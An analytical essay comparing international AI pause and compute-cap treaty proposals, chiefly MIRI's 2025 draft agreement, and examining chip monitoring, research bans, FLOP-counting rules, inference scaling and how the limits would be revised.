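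Proving that one model is safe wouldn't be enough to end either kind of pause safely. Miotti points out that if one company learned to control its AI, something would still have to stop other companies from releasing dangerous AI. The Existential Risk Observatory doubts that a safe AI would automatically protect people from unsafe ones, and says researchers have done little work on whether it could.

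### Which pause could governments accept?

The Existential Risk Observatory argued in TIME that many people would find PauseAI's treaty politically unacceptable, because human-level AI might still be a long way off and existing AI does a lot of good. Under a conditional treaty, companies could keep selling current models and developing narrow AI for uses such as new medicines. Governments would agree to a sacrifice they might never have to make. Once the most powerful countries had joined, they would want to check on each other and stop anyone else from building uncontrollable AI. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and the group hoped that people close to him, such as Elon Musk and Ivanka Trump, would take the risk seriously.

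PauseAI's proposal appeared a month before the article but addresses the same doubts. It cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans supported a pause. It answers the worry about competition by asking every country to pause together. It also warns that relying entirely on tests of models "is not enough".

The conditional treaty is easier to sign because it requires little at first, but for the same reason signing it is a weaker sign of commitment. A government could join expecting never to have to pause, then dispute the evidence when a leading company's model failed a test. An immediate pause would show much sooner whether countries were willing to accept the burdens of pausing.

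Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that even their treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after AI causes concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report such incidents now. A limited accident might persuade governments to adopt either kind of pause, but the first serious accident may not be limited.

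## The 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement of fifteen articles for governments to adapt. They wanted AI development to halt before any accident could happen. They argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run it as well as what they train next. The draft sets a fixed compute cap and puts nearly all AI chips under monitoring. It also bans research that would let developers do more with the same compute, so the cap wouldn't have to fall if the ban worked.

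### Two versions of the treaty

The draft starts from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, is an earlier version of the draft. Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

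The book's version and the November version differ mainly in who is in charge. In the book's version, a new International Superintelligence Agency would carry out inspections, and a council of 15 countries would decide most questions by majority vote. In the November version, the council would start with only the United States and China, and either could block any decision. The two countries' intelligence agencies would do much of the checking, and a technical body would coordinate the work.

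The November version requires the council to decide by consensus, so neither China nor the United States could be outvoted, but this weakens inspections. A government that suspected a secret data centre could request a short-notice inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Because approval requires consensus, China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one in the United States. Other governments would find a veto suspicious, but they still wouldn't know what was inside the building.

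Approval for medium-sized training runs also became stricter. *If Anyone Builds It* would let a developer go ahead if the agency hadn't replied within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. In the November version, an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site must both approve the run in writing, and the draft gives them no deadline. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $10,000, so an American university could need a Chinese inspector's approval for a fairly modest experiment.

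The developer would have to submit its code, which could use only techniques on an approved list, and let the technical body examine its training data. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body would share what it learned with both governments, so American companies would in effect be showing their methods to China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

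People could keep using existing models of any size, which Miotti and Wasil's treaty would not allow. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the cap, and nobody could recall the ones that people had downloaded. A separate, lower limit on post-training would prevent large modifications to existing models. The technical body could also allow exceptions to the cap for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

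### Why the cap starts below the frontier

MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff. The driver has almost no idea how far away the cliff is, so the sensible response is to brake immediately. Scaling laws don't help much in judging how close the danger is, because they predict a model's loss, and nobody can reliably forecast dangerous abilities from loss.

The thresholds are therefore a gamble, as MIRI acknowledges. The upper one assumes that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement takes effect. Because nobody would check runs as small as 10^22 FLOP, the lower one assumes that this amount would still be too little if someone secretly developed better methods.

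MIRI also thought that the best models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If many people had such a system, governments would find it much harder to enforce a ban on research.

MIRI would accept somewhat better models if they were safe, but it doesn't know how much better they could safely be, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. Someone who mainly feared job losses might instead want a cap so low that no new model could ever beat the existing ones.

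A low starting limit also leaves room for methods to improve while governments negotiate. If efficiency rises 3-fold a year, permitted runs would take about 15 months to catch up with DeepSeek-R1. If it rises 16-fold to 60-fold a year, as MIRI estimated a month after publishing the draft, they would catch up in four to six months, well short of the one to two years that MIRI had allowed for the agreement to take effect. The draft lets the technical body change the limit, and if the later estimate is even roughly right, negotiators would need to lower it before signing.

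### Finding the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring. Companies would still own their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were, but groups of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to larger sites. Their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

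Scher and colleagues would start with the largest groups, which are the easiest to find and the quickest to complete a banned run.

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Days to reach 10^22 FLOP | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 | 11,691 | Never |

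The monitoring dates closely match the time a group of chips of each listed size would need to complete a banned run. A group of 1,000 chips would come under monitoring just before it could complete one. The schedule works less well for sizes between those listed. A group of 9,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 31 hours, but inspectors might not arrive until day 10. The schedule allows two years to find the smallest groups, although the agreement itself requires governments to find them all within 120 days.

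Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses a similar amount of power and a government could secretly convert one into a data centre.

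For smaller groups of chips, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and reports from whistleblowers. They could pay owners to hand over chips, and police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a thousand groups of 100 chips, each able to complete a banned run in about four months.

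New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that only about three factories make the main processors. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could limit total production so that no country built up a large stockpile.

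### What 16 chips can do

An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. Sixteen of them can therefore perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 = 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and the time they need to reach the cap is

10^24 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6.31 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

This assumes the chips always run at full speed. In practice developers might get half that speed, which would double the time to four years. But an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a developer who used that format at half of full speed would again need two years.

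MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own enough chips to require monitoring. But that many chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the owner of an unmonitored group could easily carry out a run that legally needed approval.

The draft that Scher presented in August 2025 set the threshold at eight chips instead of 16. The lower threshold would double the time needed for a banned training run, but governments would have to find many more groups of chips, and MIRI admits that even groups of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

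The calculation also assumes that each group works alone. Ten groups of 16 chips in different buildings could together reach the cap in 73 days if they lost no time exchanging data. The agreement would prohibit this because it treats chips working on the same job as a single group, but inspectors would still have to detect it. In April 2026 MIRI published research on how to detect such operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six papers for a workshop in Seoul includes work on how seriously distributed training threatens compute limits and how governments could respond.

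### Checking how the chips are used

At monitored sites, companies could run existing models, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody was secretly training a large new one. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips, as Al Ramiah and colleagues also proposed. Training requires the groups to exchange large updates to the model's weights, but running a finished model requires very little communication between them, so the data centre could still serve customers.

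Inspectors could also ask the operator for a list of completed jobs and rerun a sample of them elsewhere. If the results matched, the list would probably be accurate. Cameras and power measurements would provide further evidence. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Scher describes this technology as early-stage. Ideally, chips would report their own work, but current chips aren't secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure versions would take another two to five years to develop, and inspectors would need to be on site until then. The agreement would also restrict research into training across distant data centres, because that research could make slow connections ineffective as a limit on training.

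### A ban on research

Without a research ban, monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips until it reached ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They generally dislike restricting research, but see no other way to make the cap last.

The ban would cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, as well as better AI chips and new ways to make them. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. The agreement would also prohibit funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't make general systems more capable. The book's version restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, while the November version restricts such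 research only if it brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Even a ban that slowed efficiency gains without stopping them would make a large difference. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, a training run at the cap after ten years would be equivalent to a run of 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. If the ban slowed the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, it would be equivalent to a run of only 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

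But progress can also come in large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate. One secret discovery of that size would outweigh ten years of slow improvement under the ban. A new kind of AI that needed far less compute would be worse, since it might make chip tracking useless.

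The ban would be easiest to enforce among a small group of experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The approved list of techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would be evidence of illegal research.

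However, tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Verification would be harder if AI systems did most of the research, since inspectors would have to watch what people asked existing models to do. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to be a serious problem, but models have improved greatly since then.

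The ban would also restrict scientific freedom, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. According to Scher, a later case about encryption code also ended without a strongly binding precedent.

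Scher thinks that banning AI research is "only a little crazy", because governments already ban research into biological and chemical weapons. But those bans cover work with few peaceful uses, whereas a better training method could help make a dangerous AI or a more useful medical assistant. The official deciding whether to allow the method might not be able to tell which.

The agreement would also hinder some safety research, because researchers learn how AI systems go wrong partly by experimenting on the most capable ones, and those would improve very little. The exceptions for safety evaluations could reduce this problem, but researchers would have to persuade the technical body to approve them, and either government could object.

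### Six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect the United States and China to accept all of this at once. An appendix gives a hypothetical example, without dates, of how the two countries could reach the full agreement in six stages.

In stage one, the two countries' leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including first-strike cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The promise would build on their 2024 understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The two countries also begin to track chips within their own borders and fund research into verification.

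In stage two, the two countries set up secure lines of communication between senior officials. Once a year, each confidentially tells the other about its most important AI systems, including what they can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are. Each also gives advance notice of its largest training runs. Other countries begin to share information voluntarily.

In stage three, the two countries negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them. The agreement takes effect in stage four. In stage five, the world works on controlling superintelligence and on related problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In stage six, it builds superintelligence using the solutions it has found.

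The first two stages don't limit how large a model anyone may train. If the first three stages took three years, threefold yearly gains in efficiency would make the cap 27 times as permissive by the end, eliminating its original safety margin. The slow approach would also give governments time to hide chips before inspectors arrived.

The early stages still have some value of their own. Countries that had already reported their data centres would need less time to verify a cap, and the communication lines could prevent misunderstandings even if no agreement followed. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss, and governments might then move through the stages quickly.

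### Warships and nuclear tests

Scher and colleagues cite several arms control treaties to show that governments can agree on numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships, which it listed by name. The treaty shows that countries sometimes accept a limit below what they already have.

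In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. The aim was to make it harder to develop larger warheads. The treaty is closer to a compute cap because it restricts a step in developing something dangerous and does not limit existing weapons.

Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that similar measures are possible, but not that they will work. The history supports this caution. After the Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, the naval powers competed to build cruisers, which it restricted much less, and Japan later withdrew. AI companies under a compute cap would similarly have more reason to look for better methods. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, partly because of disputes about verification.

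A limit in kilotons stays meaningful because a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974, whereas a 10^24 FLOP training run produces a better model every year. None of the arms treaties had to ban a whole field of civilian research to keep its limits meaningful.

AI is also much more valuable commercially than the things that earlier treaties restricted. Scher compares it with the ozone-damaging chemicals that countries agreed to phase out in the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when Scher spoke. The size of a market and a company's stock market value aren't directly comparable, but AI companies would clearly have far more to lose.

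### Power and the American lead

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places and tracks researchers, but they think the default path is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company learned to control superintelligence, one to ten people might have unrivalled power over everyone else. Under the agreement, narrow legal powers and shared control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

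This reply depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon. If it is many decades away, people would live under the monitoring for a long time without avoiding much danger. The agreement has no end date, and one of the two countries with the most power over it is already authoritarian.

The United States would also lose its technological lead under the agreement. Scher and colleagues list this as a downside, but don't think the lead is worth much if superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. They also estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so the United States would need China's agreement anyway. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence could control it would have much more reason to reject the agreement.

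American companies would keep some of their advantage, because they could still use their chips to run existing models. It is uncertain whether China would join. A MIRI memo updated in October 2026 lists Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of international cooperation on AI governance. They show that China is willing to talk, but joining a halt enforced partly by American inspectors would be a much larger commitment.

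### Countries outside the agreement

A country that refused to join could continue alone and attract researchers from countries that had stopped, which might make cautious countries hesitate to join. MIRI replies that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control almost the entire supply of advanced chips, so outsiders couldn't replace their chips as they wore out. Members would also have to stop their citizens from helping with banned research abroad.

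Countries that joined would get access to monitored chips, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project that was trying to build superintelligence, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Leaving the agreement would also be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large groups of chips or hand them over. Under the 2023 treaty, a country could keep building data centres until the day it left. But a government that had decided to race for superintelligence might ignore the rule, and attacking a nuclear-armed country to enforce it would be very dangerous.

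MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to dangerous weapons programmes. North Korea is a discouraging example, since it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. By MIRI's own argument, a single failure of this kind with superintelligence could be fatal. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear material because so few companies can make them. But MIRI concedes that a country outside the agreement could, over many years, make up for a lack of chips by finding better methods.

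### Dependence on current methods

The agreement works best while powerful AI requires a large number of chips. Scher and colleagues noticed early signs that this was changing, as companies found ways to improve results by using more compute during inference. In August 2026, MIRI published research on what this trend means for training thresholds. If models can become much more capable after training, a cap on training addresses less and less of the problem.

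Destroying the chips would give more protection than monitoring them, because any country that wanted to build superintelligence would first have to rebuild the industry. That might take a decade or more, which would give others time to stop it. Scher and colleagues decided against destruction because they were optimistic that governments could monitor the chips, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. If monitoring failed, however, a country could take over its own data centres and start a huge training run almost immediately.

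In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate. The draft appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026. A paper in MIRI's workshop collection from the same month examines how governments might lose the ability to control AI if they wait.

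## What the limits count and what they miss

A training run can be legal under one proposal and illegal under another even if both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, because proposals count FLOP differently. They differ on which arithmetic operations count and on whether to include the computation used for an earlier model that supplied the starting weights or training data. Most proposals leave out inference, which has become an important source of model capability since the first drafts appeared.

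### Three ways to count an operation

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Shorter formats of 16, 8 or even 4 bits are less precise than the 32-bit format, but they let a chip do more operations per second. A modern training run uses short formats for most of the work and the 32-bit format for steps where small errors would build up.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty, as published in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and has no rule for converting operations in other number formats.

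Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit operation as their unit. They would count each run in two ways, by converting every operation into its 16-bit equivalent and by adding up all operations regardless of format, and then apply the higher figure. The second count stops a developer from halving the total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds* weights each multiplication by its number format, counting a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 "standard FLOP", an 8-bit one as 1.0, 16-bit as 1.2, 32-bit as 1.3 and 64-bit as 1.33. The weights rise much more slowly than the number of bits because Dalrymple wanted them to reflect how well a model learns in each format. Researchers could set them by comparing runs that differ only in number format, and Dalrymple called the first figures negotiable.

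Suppose a developer performs 6 × 10^23 operations in 8-bit format, 3 × 10^23 in 16-bit and 6 × 10^22 in 32-bit, for a total of 9.6 × 10^23. Neither treaty gives a conversion rate, so in the table an operation with twice as many bits counts double. The table uses a cap of 10^24 throughout, although Dalrymple did not specify one.

| Rule | How to read it | Total (FLOP) | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Count only 32-bit operations | 6 × 10^22 | Yes |
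| Miotti and Wasil | Convert the shorter formats to 32-bit | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Compare the two counts for the whole run | 9.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Take the higher count for each operation | 1.02 × 10^24 | No |
| Dalrymple | Weight multiplications and additions | 1.04 × 10^24 | No |
| Dalrymple | Weight multiplications only | 5.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

Scher and colleagues leave open whether to compare their two counts once or for each operation. If they are compared for each operation, the 32-bit steps count double while the 8-bit steps keep their full value, which puts the run over the cap. Dalrymple gives weights only for multiplications, but about half the operations in training are additions. If additions count as zero, the run is well within the limit.

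Excluding the literal 32-bit count, the highest total is about 2.9 times the lowest. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would offset that difference in about a year. But developers would probably plan their runs to finish just under the cap, so inspectors would often face these disputes unless a technical annex settled them in advance.

### Inherited computation

A developer who starts from an existing model, or trains on text that another model wrote, benefits from earlier computation. Under Dalrymple's rule, the total for a new model includes the computation used to train any base model and any model that generated training data, then whatever went into those models, and so on back to September 2021.

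Under a safe harbour, developers can ignore where their data came from if the model starts from random numbers and learns only from data that provably existed before September 2021. The date presumably matters because AI had written very little of the internet's text by then. The data must also be in random order, which stops a developer from cutting old text into words and rearranging them into something new. But the safe harbour would still exempt a developer who used a powerful model to choose which old documents to keep. Few developers would qualify today, since a model trained only on such old data would know nothing about the past five years.

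Suppose OpenAI had trained its small model gpt-oss-20b entirely on text from the larger gpt-oss-120b. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, uses estimates of 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the small model and 4.9 × 10^24 for the large one. The small model alone is at about half the cap. Dalrymple's rule would add the large model's compute, bringing the total to about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the cap, even before counting the computation that produced the text.

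Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so they would count only the small model's training. Inspectors would still see the training data and could refuse approval. Miotti and Wasil's limit applies to the compute "required to develop" a system. That could mean the small model's training compute alone, or it could also include the large model's, since the small model couldn't exist without the large one.

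Existing law has a similar gap. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it doesn't settle whether the larger model's training counts if that model was below the threshold. They recommend assuming that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to 10-fold. Multiplying the small model's compute by ten happens to give the same 5.5 × 10^24, and a regulator could do this calculation without knowing anything about the larger model.

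Dalrymple's rule would also ban harmless models. If a student trained a toy model on a few pages written by GPT-6 Astra, the toy model would count as having used nearly 10^27 FLOP. The student couldn't calculate the total unless OpenAI published its figures.

### A lower limit for post-training

Scher and colleagues would let people keep existing models, even those above the cap. Under the main cap alone, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP of new training to one of these models. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so one post-training run could add at most about 3 per cent to its training compute.

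This leaves room for ordinary fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain of about 2 per cent in a language model's performance once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. A single run of 10^23 FLOP could not reach that level for any model above the cap, because it is less than a tenth of the compute used to train such a model. However, fine-tuning can improve narrow skills such as mathematics by much more.

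Further training can also teach an existing model to reason at length, and the limit would probably matter most for this kind of training. Rounded estimates put the training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3. The difference suggests that the extra training took several times the proposed limit, although better methods could reduce the compute needed.

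The limit applies to each run, and Scher and colleagues don't say whether compute from successive runs is added together. If it isn't, ten runs just under the limit could add almost 10^24 FLOP to an old model, though inspectors would have to approve each one. It is also unclear whether the limit covers new models. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that they intend it for models that predate the agreement, but their definition of post-training includes newer ones. On a literal reading, a developer who used 7 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^23 for post-training would break the lower limit while staying under the main cap.

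*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and only this one bans post-training above a fixed level. The closest example in legislation is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, a model already covered by the bill would have counted as a new model after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Ability from longer reasoning

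A cap on training compute also misses gains from using more compute during inference. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) questioned whether crossing a compute threshold changes a model's risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker also objected that thresholds don't count many improvements because those improvements add nothing to training FLOP.

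Two months later, OpenAI announced o1, which made the objection much more concrete. Models like o1 write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better when that chain can be longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference.

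Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has tried to separate this effect from what post-training adds directly. He looked at reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* attributes only 6 percentage points of improvement to reinforcement learning when the model reasons no longer than before. The training also taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points, or 82 per cent of the total gain. But those 28 points also depended on the post-training, so a strict limit on it could reduce both gains.

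*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes how much recent progress comes from extra inference. AI naturally uses more compute on a longer job, just as a person needs more hours, so the post reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that make AI more expensive relative to a person doing the same work. It tentatively attributes most of the gains in 2025 to better models instead. Limits on training and on research into better methods would have more effect on such gains.

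Ruiloba Portilla used published test results to estimate how much inference can replace training. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (small pieces of text), while models trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts imply only about 14-fold. If either ratio held for two further tenfold increases in training compute, a 10^24 FLOP model would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference to match a 10^27 FLOP model, so Ord's figure of 10,000 is arithmetically plausible.

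The rates probably don't hold that far. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from extra tokens as gpt-oss-20b did. A training cap therefore still limits what a model can do, but less strictly than it appears to. On most of the tests, the point at which scores level off has also moved upward over time.

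Long reasoning is also expensive, which should restrict how many people can use it. The expense is less of a barrier to some kinds of misuse. Ord notes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need strong performance on only a few tasks, and could spend heavily on each.

Inference can also supply data for the next round of training. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and after 40 days it could play at a professional level even without searching through possible moves. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a company use the method successfully for language models. But the data is getting cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls about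 73-fold a year.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer with the inspectors' approval could use up to 10^24 FLOP to train a new model in every round, because earlier rounds don't count toward the cap. Dalrymple would add the rounds together, so two rounds of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would break the cap.

Drafters could add inference to the training total, but Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this would face serious problems. For example, total inference on a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, so even a weak chatbot would break the cap if it became popular enough. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, for models whose post-training prepares them to reason at length. This would complicate the rule and blur the line between covered and exempt models. The laws that *Beyond Training*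 (2026) reviews use only training compute to determine which models their duties cover.

### A second cap, on speed

Anthony Aguirre would limit the computation that goes into each output instead of adding up all of a model's inference. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that no more than 10^27 FLOP should go into any output and that no AI system should run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their compute once they reached a hundredth of either limit.

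The first cap covers training and inference together. In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output, including the training of a larger model that supplied data. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input. It also leaves out discarded trial models, so a company could train many models, keep the best and count only that one.

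About 100,000 H100s working together would reach the speed limit. Separate conversations don't contribute to each other's outputs, so a company should be able to serve millions of users without their combined computation counting toward the limit. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would have to produce about 50 million tokens a second to reach the limit, far more than any one user could read.

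For the same reason, the speed limit does little about Ord's example. The model gpt-oss-120b needs roughly 10^10 FLOP per token. Even 10,000 times the 1.6 million tokens in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison would need only 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take less than two seconds at the permitted speed. Aguirre mainly wants to prevent runaway superintelligence, and accepts that compute caps are unlikely to stop dangerous AGI unless they are quite low. He would deal with AGI mostly through strict legal liability and licensing.

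When Aguirre proposed the training cap, no model's training compute had reached it, but GPT-6 Astra has since come close. Astra could already exceed the cap if the count included earlier models that helped produce its data. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a plan by Miotti with the same training cap and a speed limit one-tenth of Aguirre's.

Aguirre would enforce both caps through the chips. Each chip contains a secret key that lets it sign messages and check permissions. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would issue renewable licences like those in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan. These licences would explicitly cover inference as well as training. Chips could also block connections to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would limit how large and fast a system could become. Eventually, each output would come with a cryptographic record of the computation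 that produced it.

Connected groups of chips that can exceed 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission. Aguirre says this is about 1,000 H100s, but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth around $5 million. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the second figure seems to assume a much shorter number format. The choice of format would therefore determine whether the owner of 200 B200s needed permission. Aguirre leaves the counting standard to an organisation such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

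People who run small models on their own computers wouldn't need permission at first, but as chips get faster, the rule would cover smaller groups of them and perhaps eventually single GPUs. Users of large AI services would depend on the governor, who could shut down a service by withholding permission. Aguirre suggests several governors could share this power, and that they could see how much computation people use without seeing their data or models. He still expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and concedes that within a country the system would look a lot like nationalising computation.

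## Who could change the limit, and what would lift it

Governments would have to revise these counting rules, and the level of the cap, as training methods changed. Both draft treaties provide for this. The power to make revisions would start with a yearly conference of all members under Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty, and would rest with the United States and China under Scher and colleagues' 2025 agreement.

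### A conference without a voting rule

The members of Miotti and Wasil's treaty would meet in Geneva a year after it took effect and at least once a year after that. They would review the cap of 10^24 FLOP and could also discuss the lower threshold. Miotti and Wasil call both numbers imperfect proxies and write that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, so they evidently expected the members to lower both. But they don't say how many votes a change would need, or whether it would bind a country that voted against it.

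If every member had to agree, the country with the most to gain from a loose limit could block every cut. Under a simple majority, countries without an AI industry could set the limit for the few that have one, and those few might leave in response.

The new international agency would eventually take over adjusting both thresholds. Miotti and Wasil give no rule for how the agency would decide or for what the conference could do if it disagreed.

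### Thirty days and two vetoes

Scher and colleagues set out a much fuller procedure. The Director-General, who runs the technical body, could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the council.

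Suppose researchers discovered a training method 7.2 times as efficient as the old one, the gain that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer. To offset that gain, the Director-General would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and could do so the same day. If either government then refused to approve the cut, the cap would return to 10^24 after 30 days and developers could use the new method at full scale.

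The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could order the same cut again. If so, one government's veto would have little effect, because that government presumably couldn't get the council to recall the Director-General unless the other government agreed. Both must also agree on whom to appoint. If they couldn't, the post would be empty and nobody could make urgent changes.

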